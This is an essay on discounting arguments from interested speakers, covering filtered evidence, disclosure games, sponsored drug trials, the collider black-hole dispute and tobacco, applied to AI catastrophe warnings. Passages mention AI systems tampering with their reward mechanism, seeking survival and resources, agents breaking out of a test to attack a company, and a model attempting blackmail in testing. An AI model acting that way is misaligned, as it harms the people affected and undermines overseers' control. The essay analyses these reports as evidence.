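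*The Role Of Arguer Credibility In Argument Evaluation* (1998) proposes a rule for arguments that pass this test at some steps and fail it at others. It divides an argument into a premise and the claim that the premise, if true, establishes the conclusion. A hearer who thinks each is at least 90% likely on his own information can accept the conclusion, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 81%, just above the 80% that the paper takes as enough for belief. He considers the speaker's reliability only where his own information leaves him below 90%. The paper discusses honest error, but the rule also works for interest. The hearer should discount the speaker's word only at the steps where he needs it.

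The argument must also be complete. The roofer may have seen daylight between the tiles and not mentioned it, in which case her belief contains information that the screwdriver test does not. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by supposing that his speakers give every step and source they relied on. Real speakers seldom do, and the argument someone publishes may be a small part of what convinced him.

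Finally, the hearer must have nothing further to learn from how the speaker chose the evidence. If the roofer tried forty beams and showed the householder the only soft one, he would be wrong to conclude much about the roof, even though the screwdriver did sink into that beam. Her interest would matter again because it affected what she showed him.

Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can ignore authority completely. A leading expert is more likely than a lesser one to know of any evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument rely on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a famous authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra. Deferring to experts is riskier when they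 have a stake in the conclusion, because they have a reason not to mention the contrary evidence they are more likely to know.

One reader of the essay objected that Yudkowsky had assumed the asymmetry, and that swapping a few words would make an equally plausible case that authority screens off argument. The order of the arrows is an assumption, and it isn't always right. An experienced nurse may see at a glance that a child is seriously ill and list the symptoms only when a colleague asks her why. Her belief came first, and the list includes only part of what she noticed. Someone who knows what she believes may learn little more from the list, but someone who has only the list would still want to know what she believes. If Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% comes from years of working with AI models and not from steps he could write down, no published argument can fully replace his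 word. His word could still be unreliable, because people can also acquire bad intuitions over many years.

### One argument, premise by premise

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has also published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. The first goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
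2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be highly competent, because people will build or select them to be, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future and direct it in ways that conflict with human welfare.

AI Impacts names four people who have discussed this argument favourably, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader who can judge the premises has almost no need of the names.

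The first premise is a forecast that has partly come true. Anyone can pay for an AI agent and watch it work through a task. It is less certain that people will give agents much larger goals, but companies expect to make money by selling agents. Their interest is evidence for the premise, because it makes them likely to do what the premise predicts.

The second premise combines several claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of stating a goal to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explains how this could happen to an AI developer. The developer gives a system a main goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the system can't easily satisfy both, its search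 for a way to reach the goal is likely to find a reading of the rules that follows their letter but not their spirit, much as corporate lawyers do with tax law.

That much is conceptual, but researchers have also studied it experimentally. Bengio mentions reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that scores it. Other researchers can repeat such experiments on models that anyone may download, so it doesn't matter who ran them first. But the second premise also includes the claim that nobody will solve the problem in time, which no experiment can establish. That is a judgement about future research, and experts disagree about it. A company that raises money to make AI safe gains if investors think the problem is serious and that the company can solve it, so anyone relying on its word on this point should give that word less weight.

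The third premise rests partly on instrumental convergence. An AI system that no longer exists cannot achieve its goal, so staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and so are money and computing power. Readers can assess this argument by reasoning alone, but they need evidence to judge whether real systems will act this way. Bengio reports that researchers have already detected such inclinations, and he acknowledges that scientists disagree about how far people might lose control. He adds that one system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies. Readers can check that from the number of people a single model already serves, but they would need expert judgement to say how quickly the copies would make progress, or whether a more competent system would end up in control.

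| Claim | What supports it | Does the speaker's interest still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents exist | Anyone can observe them | No |
| Goals are hard to state without loopholes | Concepts and reproducible experiments | No |
| Nobody will solve this in time | Expert judgement | Yes |
| Survival and resources help with almost any goal | Concepts | No |
| Powerful systems will seek them | Experiments so far, then expert judgement | Only beyond the experiments |
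| Greater competence will bring control | Expert judgement | Yes |

Suppose a reader puts the first premise at 95%, the second at 40% given the first, and the third at 50% given both. Multiplying these gives the argument's conclusion a probability of 19%. His overall estimate of catastrophe could be higher, since the danger could be real for other reasons. If he would raise the second premise to 60% on an AI executive's word, the conclusion would rise to 28.5%. If someone then convinces him that the executive's word is worthless, the figure falls back to 19%, which never depended on the executive.

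Critics can also challenge a public argument without discussing the speaker's motives. AI Impacts prints objections beside each argument, including the objection that this one seems to apply equally to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that often conflict with the public's, and they are more competent than any individual, yet they have not taken permanent control of the future. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain what is different about AI. One reader replied that some corporations might threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check. Bengio's essay suggests another answer, that bargains between rivals hold only while neither can be confident of defeating the other, and a system much smarter than people might be confident. The disagreement is then about how large an advantage AI will have and whether people could keep it in check.

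Bengio brings up motives once. He argues that faster medical progress is not worth a real risk that everyone dies, then remarks that the case for going faster often comes from rich individuals and corporate lobbies. That remark should not affect whether a reader accepts his comparison of risk and benefit.

The last of AI Impacts' ten arguments is based only on what experts think. In several relevant groups, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is between 0.4% and 5%. Readers of an online forum voted on the arguments and found this one the least compelling, which surprised one commenter. But expert opinion should matter far less to people who believe they have properly assessed the other nine arguments, and so have little to learn from it, than to people who can't assess them.

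### Hearers who cannot judge

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot know whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and the novice will also struggle to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. So even when an argument is public, a novice can read all of it and still be relying on the speaker.

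Goldman finds five other things that might help: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

If one expert answers every point her rival makes and he never manages to answer hers, she probably knows more, even if a novice can't tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman calls this indirect justification, since the novice is using the argument as evidence about the person who makes it. He warns that quick and fluent replies are a poor sign of expertise, because witnesses can practise them.

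Agreement can be weak evidence, as it was with the five roofers from one firm. Goldman shows that an extra expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Interest is therefore one clue among several, though Goldman notes that it is often one of the easier ones for a novice to find. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the companies might have chosen better drugs to study. Goldman worries more about a bias that an entire field shares,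 such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens and credit whoever predicted it correctly. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit whoever made it. Listeners can judge the same experts by their smaller predictions, but AI Impacts knows of no relevant group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

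A novice who finds an argument convincing may also have good reason to distrust that feeling. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric ancient history, then by a rebuttal, and then by the reply to that rebuttal. He concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they are and keep his prior belief. He still trusts his own reasoning in most other fields.

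Suppose a hearer is convinced by 90% of sound arguments on a subject and 80% of unsound ones. If a new argument convinces him, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so by Bayes' rule a 10% probability that the argument is sound rises to 11%. The speaker's interest then matters again, because someone with a fortune at stake can pay for better writing and more rehearsal, and so can make an unsound argument more convincing. The hearer should be just as wary of clever arguments that AI is safe. He can't get his prior from either kind of argument, and may have to go back to the experts for it.

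### The collider

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider. A few critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes, which might grow and swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines how a judge could decide whether to stop the collider. The physicists had published their arguments, but almost everyone able to evaluate those arguments had a stake in the answer.

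The case for collider safety changed more than once. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. By 2003 the argument was that any black holes would evaporate at once. Then William Unruh, a respected theorist, questioned the reasoning behind evaporation, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a third argument.

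Giddings and Mangano first calculated how fast a black hole would grow if it did not evaporate. The answer depended on how many dimensions the universe has, and in one scenario the Earth might have only 300,000 years left. They therefore looked for evidence in space. Cosmic rays strike stars with energies comparable to the collider's, so if such collisions made dangerous black holes, some very dense stars should have trapped them and been destroyed. They found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field that still exist, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

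Astronomers study white dwarfs for reasons that have nothing to do with CERN, so a physicist with the right training could check the argument without trusting Mangano or Giddings. She could ignore that Mangano worked at CERN and that Giddings had been accepted for a visiting post there. But John Ellis, a CERN physicist, suspected that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the paper. Johnson, a law professor, spent far longer on the subject than a judge could, and he still didn't feel able to say which side was right. He writes that the experts feared either for their livelihoods or for their lives. Many of those who could judge the argument were CERN's own users, since according to CERN half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

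Goldman's clues give a mixed result. Professional bodies of physicists endorsed CERN's conclusion, but they shared its interest. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist outside the field, published two objections. Giddings and Mangano answered one within 19 days but did not mention the other. That omission counts slightly in Plaga's favour, though they may only have wanted to avoid giving him more attention. Two physicists whose model he had used for the first objection helped to write a paper arguing that there was no danger, which counts against him.

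Because the documents were public, Johnson, a lawyer, could also see without using any physics that later documents overstated the original finding. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk. Five physicists from CERN's Theory Division, relying on that paper, concluded in their own report that there was "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee that reviewed their report said that it excluded any possibility of danger. These are three different claims, and the evidence supported only the first.

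Even a perfect calculation would not have settled what counts as "significant". Johnson reports that four physicists who assessed an earlier collider in New York described a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable. With six billion people alive, that meant 1.2 million expected deaths. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and the people who will run the experiment have an interest in setting the limit high, however good their physics is.

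Johnson thought CERN's assurances badly lacked independence, but he also thought the odds of disaster were very slim. These opinions are consistent, since a weak reassurance is not evidence of danger. The collider has since run for years at close to its full design energy. That counts against the critic Otto Rössler's calculation that the Earth might be destroyed slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions, but it is not evidence against a black hole that would take 300,000 years to destroy it.

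A public argument can still help people who don't understand it, if someone who does would gain by finding a mistake. Few particle physicists stood to gain by finding one in the argument that the collider was safe. Johnson points out that a physicist who raised the alarm would be ridiculed if nothing happened. If she stopped the collider, colleagues would blame her for ruining the experiment, and nobody could ever prove her right. He cites a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero to create such critics deliberately, by appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try to prove that it is real. In AI, more people already have a reason to look for mistakes. Yann LeCun's company would benefit if he found one in the argument for catastrophe, and safety researchers would benefit if they found one in the argument against it.

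## What a selective speaker leaves out

A roofer who shows a householder the only soft beam out of forty can mislead him without lying. The beam is an example of filtered evidence, the usual name for true evidence that someone selected because it supports one side.

### Three heads from ten flips

Yudkowsky gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin is biased to land either heads or tails two-thirds of the time, and each bias is equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability of the coin favouring heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

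Zack Davis works out two of the possibilities in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). Perhaps the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed. A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads, so three heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2. The hearer should think it 8 to 1, or 89% likely, that the coin favours heads. Or perhaps she reports every head and no tails. He can then infer that the other seven flips were tails, and each of those halves the odds:

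2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16

The odds are now 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails, so the probability that it favours heads is only 6%. A hearer who knows the speaker's rule can correct for it, but one who mistakes the second speaker for the first will be 89% confident that the coin favours heads, even though she has told him nothing false.

Usually he knows neither her rule for what to report nor the number of flips. Suppose he knows that she reports every head and no tails, but not how many times she flipped the coin. If she flipped it three times, the odds are 8 to 1 for heads. If she flipped it six times, the odds are even, and they halve with each further flip. If he thought three flips and ten flips equally likely beforehand, he should end at 51%, so he has learned almost nothing from her report. He should also end at 51% if he knows there were ten flips but thinks it equally likely that she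 reported every head or that she picked three flips at random and reported the results, whatever they were.

Many advocates follow another rule, which is to make three good points and stop. A speaker who reports three heads whenever she has at least three will be able to do so 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, which raises the hearer's probability that it favours heads from 50% to 59%. If she has a hundred flips to choose from, she will practically always find three heads whichever way the coin is biased, so he should stay at 50%. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After ten thousand flips, a speaker could report only the tails, about a hundred of them, and convince a trusting audience that the coin nearly always lands tails.

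In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, argued that reasoning about why a speaker said something is far harder than reasoning from what she said. To do it perfectly, a listener would have to consider every rule she might be following, and Demski concluded that no computer program could do this consistently for all of them. People therefore have to rely on rough guesses about a few likely rules.

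Davis worries less about rare schemers than about honest people who all leave out the same things. If only Helga reports too many heads, her reports will differ from everyone else's and hearers can allow for it. In his model of shared omissions, nine facts bear on a decision. Three suit a community's politics, three suit its opponents' and three suit neither. The community punishes anyone who mentions fewer than three welcome facts for each unwelcome one. Each member can safely mention one unwelcome fact, and since they don't all choose the same one, all nine facts get mentioned, but the unwelcome ones only a third as often. Davis admits that he made up the assumptions. He was writing about political pressure on the Rationalists, not about AI, though David Karpf assigns almost everyone in AI safety to that movement. If members of any close community hesitate to repeat facts that embarrass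 it, a hundred sincere members can give an outsider the same lopsided picture.

Davis suggests that people who filter what they say should tell their listeners how they filter it. A researcher who announces that she will list only the reasons for alarm has told her audience that she is following the second rule in the coin example, so they can correct for it.

### What an advocate's argument is still worth

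In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that a hearer shouldn't ignore advocates altogether, because making a convincing case is hard work, and for many false claims an advocate with ordinary resources can't do it. If she succeeds, the claim is therefore somewhat more likely to be true. In dkl9's view, a hearer who is easily convinced of falsehoods is "convinced by the wrong things".

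The strength of this reply depends on how much material the advocate had to choose from. Suppose each beam has a 50% chance of a soft spot in a failing roof and a 2% chance in a sound one, independently of the other beams. The roofer tests some of the beams and shows the householder a soft one if she finds any. As before, he starts with a 10% probability that the roof is failing.

| Beams she tested | Likelihood ratio of one soft beam | Probability that the roof is failing |
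|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 74% |
| 5 | 10 | 53% |
| 40 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 200 | 1.02 | 10% |

dkl9 is right about small subjects but wrong about large, much-discussed ones, where an advocate can draw on thousands of experiments, anecdotes and quotations. A few striking examples there are weak evidence of which side is right. The hearer can learn more by asking how much evidence the advocate examined than by asking what she is paid.

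Even good arguments for a claim can lower a listener's confidence in it if the speaker has selected them. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes on Gwern Branwen's website, includes a calculation by a reader called nshepperd. It assumes that the quality of arguments for a claim averages 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An advocate presents four arguments, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. If they were picked at random, they would favour the claim by about 2.3 to 1. If they are the best four of six, they favour it by only 1.29 to 1. If they are the best four of ten, the ratio is 0.40 to 1 and they count against the claim, because someone with ten arguments for a true claim would probably have found something better. By this reasoning, people who have spent twenty years looking for arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe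 should be able to produce better ones than someone who began last week, and so should a company's lobbyists who have spent years looking for arguments that it won't.

The hearer should lose confidence when the advocate finishes. In the comments below his essay, Yudkowsky discusses a clever arguer who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The hearer starts out 50% confident that it does and becomes more confident with each favourable sign the arguer points out, since each rules out the possibility that he had nothing more to say. When the arguer reaches his conclusion, the hearer's confidence drops sharply, because there are no more signs to come. Another reader added that if lightning killed the arguer just after he had begun, the hearer should stay at about 50%, because he would have learned nothing from arguments he never heard.

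Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who follows a dispute closely enough to be annoyed by an opponent's argument probably already knows the best arguments for his own side. He learns nothing new when the opponent leaves them out, so he should take into account any new fact the opponent mentions. Filtering is mainly a danger to people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side.

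### What silence tells a hearer

In the coin example, the hearer drew a conclusion from seven flips that nobody mentioned. Economists have asked how far such inferences can go when the speaker knows that people will make them. Suppose ten house sellers each have a roof survey, with a different score from 1 to 10, which they can hide but can't forge. If all ten keep quiet, buyers will assume an average roof, 5.5. The seller with a 10 does better by showing her survey. The other nine now average 5, so the seller with a 9 shows his as well, and this continues until only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the survey. Buyers should therefore assume that a seller who keeps quiet has a roof that scored 1.

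Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of it for a salesman who may withhold information about a product but may not misreport it. A buyer who responds sensibly to whatever he hears will suspect that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything relevant. An obvious interest does no harm in this model, because the buyer's suspicion leads the salesman to disclose the truth.

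The proof assumes that disclosure is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom left to others the case where nobody can check how much data the salesman has. He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few observations. The salesman then reports his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A newspaper reader who gets three examples from a campaigner is in the same position.

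*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists three reasons unravelling can fail. The speaker may want the hearer to believe different things depending on what she knows, disclosure may itself be a burden to her, or the hearer may not know what evidence she has. The third reason matters most for warnings. Suppose that 10% of roofs are failing, that surveys are always accurate, and that a seller who has a survey shows it only if the roof is sound. If he shows nothing, the buyer's conclusion depends on how likely he was to have a survey. The buyer should put the chance that the roof is failing at 12% if that likelihood was 20%, and at 53% if it was 90%.

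Rappoport proves more generally that a speaker does better if her hearers think she has less evidence, whatever she actually knows. He relates this to a finding that American jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, perhaps because they notice which tests the prosecutor hasn't mentioned. An AI company known to test its models heavily should likewise have to show more evidence than a professor with one computer to alarm or reassure people, so it has a reason to seem less well informed than it is.

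A skilful speaker can make her selection look complete. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), if hearers can't check how much data she saw, her best strategy is roughly to exaggerate and then disclose a large set of good and bad results in the proportions they would expect if the exaggeration were true. In the coin example, she would report two heads for every tail, leaving out as many tails as necessary. A few concessions to the other side are therefore weak evidence that a speaker is being candid. She also gains by collecting more data than she needs to find out the truth, because it gives her more results to choose from.

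Laboratory experiments suggest that speakers understand these incentives better than hearers do. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave one participant a pool of verifiable evidence and let them choose what to show another. The results followed the main qualitative predictions of the theory. In another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, speakers disclosed more unfavourable information when they could reveal two attributes instead of one. They expected hearers who saw only one attribute to be suspicious about the other, but the hearers did not become more suspicious. Hearers like these won't penalise silence as Milgrom's buyer does, so a speaker may be able to leave out unfavourable information without being doubted for it.

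### When advocates compete

A hearer who can't tell what one advocate has left out may be able to ask an opponent. If one speaker reports every head in ten coin flips and another reports every tail, the hearer learns all ten results without having to understand either speaker's motives. Yudkowsky says courts rely on this idea, since either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to present each piece of evidence.

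Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between speakers helps a hearer. A sophisticated hearer who knows what the relevant facts are about and what the speaker wants may not need a second speaker, because unravelling will lead the first to disclose those facts. For a hearer who is naive or poorly informed, adding speakers is not generally enough. But if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the hearer's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

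This depends on the opponents having access to the same facts. If everyone who has tested an unreleased AI model works for the company that made it, an outside critic can dispute their reasoning but can't supply the test results they left out. It also depends on the hearer having time to hear all the facts. Suppose each side may report only three of the ten flips, and one reports three heads while the other reports three tails. A coin favouring heads is exactly as likely to allow this as one favouring tails, so the hearer has learned nothing about which side the coin favours. A television debate with one guest on each side may leave viewers in this position even if nearly all the evidence favours one guest.

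When disclosing evidence is a burden, adding a second speaker can harm the hearer. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) consider people who hold different opinions but agree on what the evidence would mean. Each expects more evidence, on average, to bring the other closer to his own opinion. A speaker who expects somebody else to provide evidence therefore has less reason to take on the burden of providing her own. If all the speakers reason this way, each discloses less, and the hearer can learn less than he would have from one of them alone.

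Opponents can also accuse each other of hiding things. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, compare a court that hears only what both parties choose to disclose with one that also lets each party cross-examine the other to try to convince the court that it withheld something. They find that cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse without suitable safeguards. A critic who says that an AI company must be concealing evidence is making the same kind of attack. Listeners should ask whether an honest company could have answered the accusation.

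### What sponsors do to drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how interests affect published evidence, because both companies and public bodies pay for drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers on the subject. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that its product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Medical Xpress (2017) gives the range of uncertainty for the first figure as 19% to 37%.

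The usual ratings of study quality don't support the obvious explanation, that companies run worse trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected which outcomes to report. The sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, which is called blinding. A reader who used only these ratings would have had no reason to trust the sponsored studies less.

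Those ratings can miss a lot of selection. A company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug, or test it on the patients most likely to benefit. It can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and rating the published trials won't reveal the omission. If two companies each run a careful trial and each finds its own drug better, readers will know something has gone wrong but may not find the problem in either paper. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

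How far a reader should discount a favourable sponsored trial depends on why sponsored trials are favourable more often than independent ones. Suppose that half of all drugs work and that an independent trial gives the right answer 90% of the time. Half of independent trials will then be favourable, and a favourable one should leave a reader 90% confident that the drug works. If sponsored trials are favourable 27% more often, their rate is 63.5%. Sponsors could reach that rate by reporting success regardless of the truth in 27% of trials, in which case a favourable result should leave the reader only 73% confident. They could also reach it by testing better drugs, about 67% of which work, in which case a favourable result should leave the reader 95% confident, more than after an independent trial.

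Better drugs can't explain everything in the review. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results about 17% less often in sponsored studies than in others. That estimate comes from only six papers, and its margin of error runs from 2% to 30%, but it suggests bias in how the studies were written up. A careful reader can catch this kind of bias, since the results and the conclusion are in the same article. But The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reports that the review found no apparent difference in how sponsored and other studies reported harms.

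Review articles leave even more to an author's judgement, since the author chooses which studies to discuss and how much weight to give them. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 such reviews. They found that 29 of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero allowed for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, the author's link to the industry was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

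Passive smoking is harmful, so these figures show how often each group gave false reassurance. Authors with links to the industry gave it 94% of the time. Even if they would always have reassured readers had passive smoking been harmless, the likelihood ratio of their reassurance could be at most 1 / 0.94, or 1.07. The limit for the other authors is about 7.5. A doctor who only counted reviews would have found 39 of the 106 reassuring and might have thought the question open. Three-quarters of those 39 came from authors with industry links, whose reassurance was almost no evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

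### Should a doctor look at who paid?

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors respond to this kind of information in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the main public funder of medical research in the United States), or mentioned no funder.

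The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a more rigorous trial. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe it were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, and the drop was similar for rigorous and less rigorous trials. They also rated the same methods as less rigorous when they knew a company had funded the trial.

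Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial, *Believe the Data*. He argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and the fairness of its reporting, not by who paid for it. He added that publicly funded researchers also have interests, since a trial that changes medical practice can advance their careers.

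Drazen's advice would be right if a summary contained everything that matters about a trial, because a doctor who had read the methods would then learn nothing more from knowing the funder. The Cochrane review suggests that the funder is still informative, since sponsored studies had more favourable results even though they scored at least as well on the standard ratings. This also makes the doctors' lower ratings for rigour more defensible than they look. A summary leaves out most of what happened in a trial, and the doctors may have used the funding to guess at the rest. They would be wrong only if they then counted the funding a second time.

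Nobody can tell from the trial whether the doctors discounted by the right amount. Kesselheim and colleagues used made-up drugs, so there was no true answer, and willingness to prescribe depends on much besides belief. A doctor might reasonably demand more proof before switching patients to a new medicine that a company is promoting. But applying the same discount to every trial is hard to defend if some trials leave much less room for selection than others. Researchers who register a trial's design and main outcome in advance, and then publish the result whatever it is, are like the speaker who promised to report flips 4, 6 and 9. Readers can discount that result much less if they check it against the registered plan and trust the choice of comparison.

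### From drug trials to warnings of catastrophe

The medical evidence undermines the view that anyone who doubts an interested speaker's argument should find the mistake or accept the conclusion, because a biased selection may contain no mistake. Each beam, flip and trial can be exactly as the speaker described it, and a hearer who has checked them all may still have good reason to withhold agreement because of who chose them. Publishing an argument makes it easier to test, but hearers can find out what was left out only if the speaker also publishes the unused material or lets opponents look through it.

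Selection matters less for claims that something can happen than for claims that it happens often. One genuine case is enough to show that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a real company, so the July attack on Hugging Face shows this even if a speaker picked it carefully. But a speaker who claims that agents often do such things also has to say how many ran without incident. When a company reports that its model tried to blackmail someone in an internal test, readers should want to know whether this happened in one run out of ten or one out of a hundred thousand, and how hard the testers tried to provoke it.

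There are two reasons not to apply the medical figures to AI. Reviewers could measure the effect of sponsorship because thousands of comparable trials exist, some funded by companies and some not. No such collection exists for warnings of extinction, so nobody can calculate how much more often speakers with a stake in the issue give them. Also, a drug company plainly gains when a trial favours its drug, but people still dispute whether an AI company gains more from alarm or from calm.

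The closest counterpart to a favourable drug trial is a company's announcement that its own product works well or is safe to use, not a warning. AI companies make such announcements whenever they release a model. The medical evidence therefore gives readers a better reason to doubt an AI company's favourable test results than to doubt its statement that the technology could kill people. A frightening result can also make the product look good if investors take it as proof that the model is powerful, and readers would then need to see the tests in which the model did nothing frightening.

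## Claims outsiders cannot check: tobacco and AI compared

From 1950 any doctor with a medical library could check the most important claim about cigarettes, but in the autumn of 2026 hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check some of the most alarming claims about AI. Defenders of AI warnings are therefore only partly right if they argue that cigarette companies denied a danger and hid research that pointed to it, whereas people who warn about AI publish their reasons for anyone to attack.

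### What a doctor could check in 1950

In May 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a study of lung cancer patients in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Of 605 men with lung cancers other than adenocarcinoma, 96.5% had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer. Graham, a surgeon, smoked heavily and had doubted that cigarettes caused the disease, so he had little reason to want this result.

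That September Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a similar study in the *British Medical Journal*, with support from Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council. They compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Among the men, 647 of the 649 with lung cancer had smoked, and so had 622 of the 649 without it. Those totals look alike because nearly all men smoked, but only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never done so, against 27 of the others. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer:

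(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14

The interviewers usually knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could test for this because some patients the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out to have something else. Those patients had smoked about as much as the others without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs had not produced the difference in smoking between patients with and without the disease.

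A sceptical doctor did not have to trust any of these four men. Other researchers could repeat the comparison without a tobacco company's permission, because hospitals all over the world had lung cancer patients who could say how much they smoked. Doll and Hill also began following about 40,000 British doctors, and by 1954 they had reported that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked.

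On 4 January 1954, most of the big American cigarette companies responded to the growing evidence against smoking with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof, according to distinguished authorities, that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research through a new industry committee. Companies that sold cigarettes would have said much the same whether or not cigarettes were harmful, so their denial alone was almost no evidence that cigarettes were safe. But a doctor who had read the studies could judge the denial without considering the companies' motives.

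He could also assess the best argument on their side, which was that smoking and cancer might go together without one causing the other. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of his time, suggested that certain genes might make people both want to smoke and tend to get lung cancer. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers and a pipe smoker, but his critics could answer him without mentioning either fact. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues considered what would follow if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and a hidden trait, such as a gene, explained the whole difference. Write p₁ for the share of smokers with the trait, p₀ for the share of non-smokers with it, r₁ for the risk of cancer with the trait and r₀ for the lower risk without it. Then:

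(p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) / (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀) ≤ p₁ / p₀

If smokers' risk of lung cancer is nine times that of non-smokers, a trait that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. This is impossible if more than about 11% of non-smokers have the trait, because more than 100% of smokers would then need to have it. Nobody had found a trait with a ratio close to nine.

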